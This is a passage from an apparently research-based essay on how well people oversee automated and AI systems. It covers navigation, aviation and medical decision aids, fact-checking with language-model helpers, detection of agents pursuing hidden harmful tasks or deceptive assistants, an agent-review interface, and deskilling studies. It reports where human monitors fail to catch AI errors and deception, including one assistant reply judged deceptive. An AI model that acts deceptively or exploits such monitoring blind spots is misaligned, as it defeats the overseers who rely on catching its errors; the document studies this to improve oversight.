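Familiarity with the area may help people catch wrong guidance. Among incidents where the reports showed whether the driver was local, 78% involved non-locals. One driver who ended up in a swamp told a reporter, "I don't know the area at all". But in 37% of all incidents, it was unclear whether the driver was local. If all of those drivers were local, the share of non-locals would fall to about half. People also use navigation devices more when they are away from home, so non-locals would make up a large share of incidents even if they were no worse at spotting errors.

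The number of deaths is a poor measure of the harm from following bad directions, because distraction played a part in 21 of the deadly incidents and the guidance in those cases may have been correct. For example, one driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

A sample from the news has other limits:

- Journalists are more likely to report deaths and odd stories than minor mishaps, so the share of incidents that were fatal is probably too high.
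- If a driver died alone, there may have been nobody to say that a navigation device was involved.
- Drivers who have just hit a building have a reason to blame the device.
- Nearly all of the reports (97%) came from five English-speaking countries.

Most importantly, news reports leave out drivers who see a muddy track, distrust the device and turn round. The sample therefore consists almost entirely of errors that people missed, so it can't be used to estimate how often people catch them. It does show that people sometimes follow wrong guidance even when, unlike the students in the experiments, their lives depend on noticing the error.

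### Displays that report and displays that command

Aviation researchers distinguish *status displays*, which show a condition such as ice on the tail, from *command displays*, which give the pilot a directive for responding to it. A status display is closer to an overview because it leaves the response to the pilot, but it may contain only one claim.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared status displays with command displays in a study of 27 pilots. Nine pilots had each type of display and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed, and the displays were sometimes wrong.

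Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong. The harm from wrong information was particularly large with the command display, and it was also greater when pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. This is some of the more direct evidence that independent knowledge helps people cope with an aid's mistakes.

A possible reason for the difference between the displays is that a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to think about what the aircraft is doing before choosing a response, and may notice that its behavior doesn't fit that diagnosis. A pilot given only an instruction can follow it without thinking about the ice.

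Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This may be right, but the condition is very strict. If a command display helps even slightly more when it is right, it could be the better choice overall at a low enough error rate, depending on how bad the rare failures are. Pilots also did worse with a wrong status display than with no aid. Leaving the decision to them didn't stop them from basing it on a false report.

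Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied the slower task of changing a flight's route because of bad weather. Thirty airline pilots each used one of three versions of a planning tool. In the first, they drew routes on a weather map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. The second could also find the shortest route within limits the pilot set, such as no more than light turbulence. The third did all this and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

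The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, so it could suggest a route that would be poor if a storm moved unexpectedly. Pilots know that forecasts are often wrong. One pilot drawing routes by hand reasoned that a storm might move farther south than predicted, and shifted the southern route to allow for it. A pilot using the third version began by comparing the computer's route with the original one. These are single examples, but they match the earlier contrast between forward and backward reasoning.

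The study found that the design strongly affected how pilots reasoned and how well they did. All the pilots could see the same weather data and draw their own routes, so the three versions differed mainly in how much the computer did and when. This finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to combine the advantages of a recommendation and an overview by putting the recommendation at the top. People may start from the recommendation even when they have all the information they need to reject it.

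### Doctors with seconds to decide

A recent experiment on emergency medicine is the hardest for supporters of overviews to explain. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians, nearly all doctors, on 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. In each case, a voice described the patient for about a minute and a half. The clinicians had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

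In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a screen collected the important facts as the voice mentioned them and marked abnormal vital signs. In the rest, the same screen also gave risk estimates and recommendations once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The table shows odds ratios for a correct decision, where 1 means no difference. If clinicians were right 56% of the time without AI, a ratio of 1.8 would raise this to about 70%.

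| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information compared with no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations compared with no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations compared with information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Information with recommendations was significantly better than no support, but information alone was not. Neither slowed clinicians down. This is evidence against the idea that a good overview is enough when time is short. But the difference between the two kinds of support was not statistically significant (last row), so the experiment doesn't establish which is better.

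The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. The clinicians made 408 decisions in cases with recommendations. In about a third of them, they had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In nearly half, they had already answered when they saw it and didn't change their answer. The recommendation could therefore have affected only about a fifth of the decisions.

When clinicians settled on an answer while the voice was still speaking, they were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with information alone, although the screens were identical up to that point. Part of this gap exists because clinicians corrected 16 wrong early answers after seeing a recommendation, so those answers were not counted in the 64% figure, but 16 corrections are too few to explain the whole gap. Some of the apparent benefit of recommendations may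 therefore be due to chance or to differences between the cases.

Right and wrong recommendations had different results among clinicians who stayed long enough to see them:

| Recommendation | Times seen | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 203 | 132 (65%) | 69 (34%) | 2 |
| Wrong | 71 | 36 (51%) | 34 (48%) | 1 |

The wrong recommendations were all about borderline decisions, which were harder anyway. After allowing for this and other differences, Mastrianni and colleagues found that whether the recommendation was right had no significant effect. Clinicians switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong recommendation only twice. Over-reliance was rare, perhaps because most clinicians had made up their minds first, as they would in a judge-first workflow. But this also meant that they ended up with the wrong answer in a third of the cases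 where the recommendation was right.

The experiment didn't test what happens when an overview is wrong, because only the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The clinicians' comments suggest they might not have checked it very carefully. Many worried about bias and over-reliance when asked about recommendations, but few had such concerns about the summary of facts, which one expected to be "pretty objective". The researchers point out that a summary can mislead by emphasising the wrong facts. They suggest the screen should also list important information that nobody has collected yet, which would also help with omissions.

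### Pilots and investors with more time

The results from pilots who had to divert to another airport are better evidence for overviews. In the Hanover scenario described earlier, pilots who had only recommendations overlooked the traffic far more often than those who had a plain table. Only two pilots in the recommendation group considered the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

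Zhang and colleagues also measured how long pilots took to decide, and did not find that recommendations led to faster decisions than highlights. After an engine failure, pilots decided about 85 seconds sooner with recommendations alone than with the plain table, 99 seconds sooner with highlights alone, and 119 seconds sooner with both. The differences among these three groups could easily be chance. When the destination airport closed and there was no hurry, the form of support made no significant difference to decision time.

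In the most urgent emergency, a passenger's heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many of them had used the table earlier in the flight and already had Casablanca in mind, so the tool's recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots without this preparation had to check the recommendation first. A recommendation may save little time if a careful person then has to build up an overview to check it.

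However, only the Hanover scenario tested whether pilots would notice bad advice, so the evidence on over-reliance comes from one decision per pilot. The researchers had expected the recommendation of Casablanca to be unpopular, because four pilots they consulted beforehand preferred to fly to Faro or return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 pilots in the study chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI. Most pilots would have chosen it anyway, so following the recommendation doesn't show whether they relied too much on the AI.

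In one comparison from that scenario, pilots who got only highlighted information overlooked the traffic in the emergency about as often as pilots who also got recommendations. The groups were so small that this proves little, but there is no sign that recommendations hurt pilots who were already familiar with the situation.

In the investment experiment by Reicherts and colleagues, each participant used both a tool that recommended funds and ExtendAI, which commented on the participant's own plan. The experiment measured how much people looked at before deciding and how they felt about the decision. It included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show how often people catch errors.

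| | Recommended funds | Comments on their own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Increase in the number of countries they invested in | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Said the tool gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Felt confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |

Neither tool led to clearly better portfolios. People who got comments spread their money slightly better across countries, and people who got recommendations spread it slightly better across industries. But results varied so much from person to person that these differences mean little, and the researchers didn't test them for significance. Recommendations were better at giving people ideas they hadn't thought of, which will be hard to match with a tool that only comments on someone's plan.

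The difference in confidence matters more for oversight. With recommendations, people examined about a third fewer funds, yet more of them felt confident in their decision. Their confidence may have been reasonable if they thought the AI knew more about investing than they did. But a manager who judges how carefully reviewers checked by asking how sure they are could easily conclude that those who checked less had checked more.

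## Experiments on overseeing language models and agents

Language models make mistakes in fluent prose on almost any subject, so researchers studying how people review their output don't always have to plant errors. Jain and colleagues used such natural mistakes in the experiment that comes closest to directly comparing directives with overviews. The AI helped people in this experiment, whereas people and an AI judged facts separately in the one described earlier. The researchers varied how much of the AI's work each group could see.

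The task was to decide whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate. The AI helper split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. For example, if the sentence called strawberries a good source of vitamin C, the helper might quote one page on how much vitamin C strawberries contain and another on how much an adult needs.

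### Evidence with and without a verdict

One group of raters had no help, and nine other groups each saw different parts of the AI's report, with about 70 people in each group. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence, and its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

A verdict alone is a directive, while search results and quotations without a verdict are close to an overview. The full report contains both.

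| What raters saw | Raters right when the AI's verdict was right | Raters right when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, explanation and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

The full report improved raters' accuracy most when its verdict was right and reduced it most when its verdict was wrong. Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that made raters more accurate when the report's verdict was right and no less accurate when it was wrong.

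The results for a verdict alone are less clear. Raters did better when the verdict was right and somewhat worse when it was wrong, though that drop could be chance. Overall, raters who saw quotations were not significantly more accurate than raters who saw only a verdict. They narrowly beat raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score, but that is weak evidence given the number of comparisons. The experiment therefore gives some support for showing raters evidence rather than a verdict, but it is not conclusive.

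Whether quotations or the full report works better also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Moving from quotations to the full report lowers the catch rate from 64% to about 45%, but also lowers false overrides from about 21% to 14%. If these rates held for other sentences and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the full report would be better if the AI was wrong less than about 26% of the time. At an error rate of 10%, quotations would be better only if a missed error were more than about three times as bad as a false override.

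Raters relied too much on the full report despite an on-screen warning that it could be misleading. In a repeat of the experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but a wrong verdict with an explanation still made them less accurate.

Raters also took longer per sentence with every form of help than with none, and longest with search results alone. This removes one of the usual arguments for directives, that they save time, at least for people whose whole job is to check.

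Jain and colleagues also tried a simple debate, in which raters saw two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts. This had no significant effect. Many raters may have ignored the reports, because together they were twice as long as any other form of help.

The experiment didn't test what happens when the quotations the AI chooses are misleading, which is the main worry about AI-written overviews. Even when the AI's verdict was wrong, its quotations may have been good. It may have found the right page and misread it, in which case the quotations would have helped raters correct the mistake.

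### Practised raters gained nothing

When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. Without help, the raters were right on 74.1% of the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. The full report with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

This resembles the campus experiment, in which the sound from the goal helped newcomers but not long-standing employees. People who already know how to look for evidence may gain little from an AI that does it for them, and its conclusions can still make their judgments worse. Some of the improvement may have another cause, such as weaker raters dropping out.

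Practice also makes the experiment's best result harder to interpret. With hybridization, where people rate only the sentences on which the AI is unsure, overall accuracy was 91.3% when raters had quotations and 89.3% when they had no help. But many raters in the 91.3% run had taken part before. Practised raters without help later reached 90.3%, so the quotations may account for only part of the gain.

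### How many of the AI's errors people can correct

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked beyond fact-checking in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources and compared the answers of 420 people with those of GPT-5-mini. Three to five people answered each question without help, and the AI answered it 20 times. The researchers then took the most common human answer and the most common AI answer. They dropped one source from the comparison because the AI got 98.3% of its questions right. The table covers the 952 remaining questions that they used for testing.

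| Kind of question | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that take a web search | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Comprehension of long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Expert-level academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Is this agent secretly doing a second, harmful task? | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Is this assistant defending false answers? | 73.3% | 81.7% |
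| Is this tutor steering the user towards a hidden goal? | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| All | 49.9% | 68.9% |

People did slightly better than the AI only at spotting tutors with a hidden goal, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link. They tended to recognise social manipulation, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. When judging agents with a secret task, people were right less than half the time.

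People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI was wrong on about 31%, so people correctly answered fewer than a third of the questions it got wrong. On roughly 28% of all questions, the AI was right and people were wrong. Overseers who always chose their own answer over the AI's would have replaced about three right answers with wrong ones for every error they corrected.

A perfect judge of whom to believe would therefore have scored 77.8%. Xu and colleagues tried several hybridization rules to approach this score. The best rule scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone, or about four questions out of 952. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small. On the questions about deception, the AI was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence could not be used to decide when to ask a person.

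These people were not experts, and real overseers may do much better in their own field. The instructions also let them consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, so some "human" answers may have been influenced by AI.

In a follow-up with newer models, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Groups of three, voting without help, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. The rise from 8.9% in the earlier study to 12.7% doesn't show a trend, because the researchers chose tasks on which AI still did poorly.

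People were also more useful checkers than a second AI, Gemini 3 Flash. They corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight sets of questions, although Gemini was more accurate overall. The correlation between whether people and a model answered a question correctly was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. This fits earlier evidence that AI systems make similar mistakes.

The clearest example comes from questions about whether a household robot should carry out a task. When the task named specific objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people would have accepted. However, people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. Most adults know a good deal about what can go wrong in a kitchen, so this may be a case where ordinary people have a strong independent world model.

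### Showing people several possible answers

Designers can avoid a single recommendation by showing several answers with a reason for each. This is closer to an overview than a directive, but unlike Miller's evaluative AI, it gives no evidence against each option.

Xu and colleagues tested this with the 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 of these set aside for testing, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so people with help did better by less than one question.

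Most of the improvement came from adopting correct suggestions. People answered about eight more questions correctly out of the 46 where the AI's top answer was right (a gain of 17.4 percentage points), and about four more out of the 76 where it was wrong (a gain of 5.3 points, which could be chance). They also tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

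Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but people did no worse on the AI's errors with help than without it. The result is better evidence that the help failed to raise the share of errors people caught than that it lowered it.

Shi and colleagues found a large drop. They showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence, to make it harder to just follow Sonnet's top answer. In another condition, Gemini split the question into parts. In the table, a catch means the group of three was right where the model was wrong, and a false override means the group was wrong where the model was right. The false override rates are calculated from the reported figures.

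| | Catch rate | False overrides | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 24% | 62.5% |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 16% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 22% | 62.5% |
| Question split into parts by Gemini | 21.8% | 11% | 64.5% |

People corrected about 40% fewer of the model's errors with either kind of help. Overall accuracy stayed almost the same with the three answers and improved slightly with the split questions, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would have missed this drop.

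A list of options can still push people towards one of them, and hiding the AI's confidence score does little good if the wording reveals it. In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic. The assistant answered "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is a man. When the user then asked about their own gender, the assistant replied that it had no information about it. All three people who judged this second reply without help correctly called it deceptive. In the list of options, the reason for "not deceptive" was firmly worded and the reason for "deceptive" was weakly worded, and two of the three people who saw the list chose "not deceptive".

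The drop in the catch rate may not be entirely due to the help. Different people took part in each condition, and the records don't show that the researchers assigned them at random. The table also compares people's answers with the answer each model gave when it worked alone, which was not always the advice people saw on the screen. For two sets of questions, the models could search the web when they worked alone but not when they helped people.

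A difference in the questions might explain why Xu and colleagues found no such drop. They tested only questions on which the AI was unsure, whereas Shi and colleagues included many on which it was confident and wrong. An unsure AI probably offers two answers that both look plausible, while a confident one may make every alternative look weak. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Splitting a question into parts

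An overseer who can't judge a whole answer might still be able to judge pieces of it. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question it was least confident about into parts, about nine on average, and answer each part. People answered the parts it was unsure about, roughly a fifth of the total, and could correct its answers to the rest. The model then combined these answers into a final one.

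Accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that require a web search, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and 25 on long texts, but it fell by 42 points on graduate-level science. Each figure is based on at most 30 questions, and those for science and Humanity's Last Exam are based on about 15 or fewer. On long texts, the AI passed only 0.5% of the parts to people, so the gain came almost entirely from the AI's own answers.

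Splitting the question made no difference on any of the three tests of deception. The AI had divided up the subject of the conversation instead of the question about it. If a user and an assistant had talked about gardening, people got questions about gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An overview can fail in the same way if its details are accurate but don't address what the overseer needs to decide.

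In the later study, Shi and colleagues had the model state the overall goal and explain how each part related to it. The catch rate still fell, perhaps because the model filled in most of the answers. On questions about different cultures, it supplied 96% of the answers, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

Leaving out the AI's conclusion can also do harm. One question asked for the Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain type of singer and 60 years after a film producer. The AI had correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the screen showed only the parts of the question, some already filled in. Each of the three people started from a different filled-in birth year and reached a different wrong answer. Showing the AI's conclusion would probably have helped here, although doing so is harmful when the conclusion is wrong.

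### Finding errors in an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well people could find errors in the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser for them. The agent records its plan, its actions and what was on the screen. The researchers tested this record and other ways of presenting the work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

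In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had failed to find the child price and estimated it instead. This happened six times, and only three people noticed. Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

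The second study tested three kinds of summary:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A short text explained the answer, with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed what a right answer had to satisfy, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | People right when the agent was wrong | People right when the agent was right | Average time per task |
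|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Each step in a flowchart can look sensible even when the final answer is wrong. The specification directed people's attention to the answer instead.

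However, each kind of summary was used for a different set of three tasks, and the agent had got only two tasks in each set wrong. The errors that people reviewed with the specification may have been easier to find.

In the third study, which was a fairer test, the researchers combined the specification with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new people each checked four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table follow from the reported accuracy and average confidence ratings.

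| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed it, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, though the difference could be due to chance, and they did not find errors more often. They were also more confident when they missed an error, which is a problem if overseers decide when to look further.

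The ticks may have caused this. The researchers prepared the lists by hand but followed the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick. Each tick is a small directive within the overview. Leaving the boxes empty for the reviewer to fill in might work better, and would bring the design closer to judging first.

Ticks and links also do little to help people notice what the agent left out. Several participants wondered whether it had missed better sources. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong," and had to trust that the search was complete.

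### Knowing how the system works

The AI Act expects overseers to understand the system they supervise. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether such understanding helps people catch mistakes. Forty-eight people with little experience of AI writing tools wrote a cover letter under time pressure, using an assistant that suggested the next sentence. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions.

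Before they started, participants watched one of two videos, chosen at random. One explained how to use the assistant, and the other also explained how it works. People who saw the longer explanation understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They also tended to accept a higher share of the flawed suggestions. Rismani and colleagues had expected the opposite and think understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

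The participants used English every day, so they could presumably have recognised most of the mistakes, but learning more about the system didn't make them use their knowledge of English.

The result needs to be replicated before anyone draws lessons for the law. In the researchers' own pilot of only eight people, those who learned how the system works accepted flawed suggestions at half the rate of the others. The type of knowledge may matter too. Learning how an assistant produces sentences is different from learning which mistakes it tends to make, and the students who had to resolve contradictory directions made good use of knowing its likely mistakes.

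### What the studies measured and which models they used

Only Jain and colleagues compared something close to a plain directive with something close to an overview. The other studies compared one kind of help with no help, compared different kinds of overview with each other, or varied the instructions given to the user.

| Study | Did it measure the catch rate? | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Yes, on sentences where the AI was unsure | Gemini 1.5 Pro as the helper, checking answers from Bard |
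| Xu and colleagues | Yes, but most results are overall accuracy | GPT-5-mini |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Yes, with few errors to catch | GPT-4o, then GPT-5 |
| Rismani and colleagues | Nearly: flawed suggestions accepted and errors left in the letter | An assistant with planted errors |

Unlike the investment experiment in the previous section, these studies all measured more than trust or confidence. But the 0.4-point gain that Xu and colleagues report from combining answers and the 91.3% from the fact-checking experiment both describe overall accuracy. Neither shows how many errors people would have caught if they had reviewed everything.

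Newer models have replaced all of those named in the table. The fact-checking results are the most dated, because the sentences come from a chatbot from late 2023 and early 2024. A quick web search would probably have exposed some of its mistakes, and people may find a current model's mistakes harder to catch, with or without quotations.

Better models also make the catch rate harder to study. Shi and colleagues rejected several tests because AI already did too well on them, including one on finding hidden backdoors in code, where a model scored 95.8%. This makes sense in a study of what people can add, because the AI left few errors to correct. But someone overseeing such a model would have to find the remaining 4.2%, and the study can't show whether people could.

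## Whether working with AI weakens the skill needed to check it

The experiments on overseeing AI tested people with the skills they already had, but years of working with AI might change those skills. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem for people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job because something unusual has gone wrong, yet the operator no longer gets the daily practice that would prepare them for it. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it by hand, which later operators won't have.

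Losing the skill needed to check AI work is different from failing to learn about a particular case. A clerk who approves an insurance claim without reading it learns nothing about that claim, but could still read the next one properly. If the clerk has become worse at reading claims, they will miss errors even when they take plenty of time.

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes *deskilling*, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from *never-skilling*, in which a novice never becomes good. Never-skilling is probably harder to notice, because the novice has no earlier performance to compare with.

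### Colonoscopies before and after an AI tool

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four clinics in Poland that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The clinics switched the tool on or off according to the date, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months or so before and after the clinics introduced the tool.

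| | Before the tool arrived | Afterwards, tool off | Afterwards, tool on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

After the AI tool was introduced, doctors' adenoma detection rate when working without it fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with the tool on, they found adenomas no more often than before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors in earlier trials of such tools had also become worse at working without AI, comparing results with and without it would make the AI look more useful than it is.

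The study tested only one form of help, a cue showing doctors where to look. If the tool did cause the drop, avoiding telling people what to do is not enough to protect a skill. The study measured how well doctors did the task, not how well they caught the AI's errors, but spotting an adenoma that the AI has missed takes much the same ability.

There are good reasons to doubt that the tool caused all of the drop:

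- The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI.
- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.
- The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the study and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Those five doctors therefore account for about two-thirds of the missing detections.
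- Clinics that started with the highest rates had the largest drops. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, with or without AI.

Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, which is some reassurance about the most dangerous growths.

Even if the tool caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so three months seems a short time to lose it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected AI support. Inattention would be no better for patients than a lost skill, but it should be easier to correct.

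### Two versions of a maths tutor

The closest test of whether the form of help matters took place in a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute sessions with nearly 1,000 students for *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which PNAS published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help.

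The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that would give the answer. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. The scores below are derived from the researchers' estimates, which adjust for factors such as earlier grades.

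| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base (answers) | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students who could get answers from GPT Base did about a sixth worse in the exam than students who had practised with books. Those who got hints from GPT Tutor did about as well as the students with books, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. The hints seem to have prevented harm without improving what students could do alone. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

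However, GPT Tutor's instructions also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. GPT Base had neither, and when the researchers asked it for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Students who used it may have done badly partly because it taught them wrong methods.

Bastani and colleagues argue against this explanation. If wrong methods had caused the exam loss, students should have done worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems where GPT Base most often reasoned wrongly. The researchers found no significant sign of this, but their estimate is imprecise. The same analysis puts the exam loss at 3.5 points for problems that GPT Base always got right, and that figure could be due to chance. A cleaner experiment would give both tutors the solutions and vary only whether the tutors reveal them to students.

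The exam tested solving problems, not catching errors in someone else's solution. The practice sessions are slightly more informative about checking. GPT Base's arithmetic mistakes lowered students' practice scores about as much as its reasoning mistakes did, although students should have found the arithmetic easier to check, so most were probably copying its answers.

### Programmers learning a new library

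In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) came closer to measuring the skill of catching errors. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the main concepts.

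The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding bugs and narrowest on those about reading code, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types.

They suggest a plausible reason. Both groups read plenty of code, but the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. If that is the reason, a person's ability to find errors could suffer more than their ability to follow the code, because an assistant that writes good code gives novices few chances to see what bad code does.

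Shen and Tamkin let programmers choose what help to ask for rather than assigning it, then sorted the programmers into six groups by watching recordings of their screens.

| What people used the assistant for | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Code, then questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 65% |
| Code only | 4 | 39% |
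| A few questions at first, then code | 4 | 35% |
| Finding and fixing errors, again and again | 4 | 24% |

People who left the checking to the AI scored even lower than people who left the writing to it. Each group had only four people, so this result only justifies further study. People who asked for explanations may also have been more eager to learn, and might have scored well with any assistant.

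In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the paper proves, as many readers think, that AI makes people slower and dumber. The finding is narrower. The quiz came straight after a short session with one library, Trio, so it measured knowledge of Trio more than general debugging ability. An engineer could still learn Trio later. Never-skilling would require the engineer to keep failing to learn one library after another, and so never learn to debug.

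### After ten minutes with a chatbot

Newer experiments are larger but shorter. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had 354 people solve 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI skipped more of these and got 57% right, compared with 73% for people who had worked alone.

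But this comparison was unfair. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and three was much easier to reach with an AI that knew the answers. This rule and an attention check removed a quarter of the people who worked alone but only 3% of those with AI. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test beforehand. The gap shrank from 16 percentage points to six (71% compared with 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

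The smaller gap is probably real, but ten minutes with a chatbot can't have made people forget what they learned about fractions at school. The people without AI had just practised on 11 problems, which could explain some of the gap. Liu and colleagues also think that quick answers make people less willing to struggle with a problem. Like the maths exam, the test measured doing the task rather than checking AI's answers.

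The researchers left the form of help to the participants, who reported afterwards how they had used it:

| Use of the AI in the second experiment | Share of those offered it | Later problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% |
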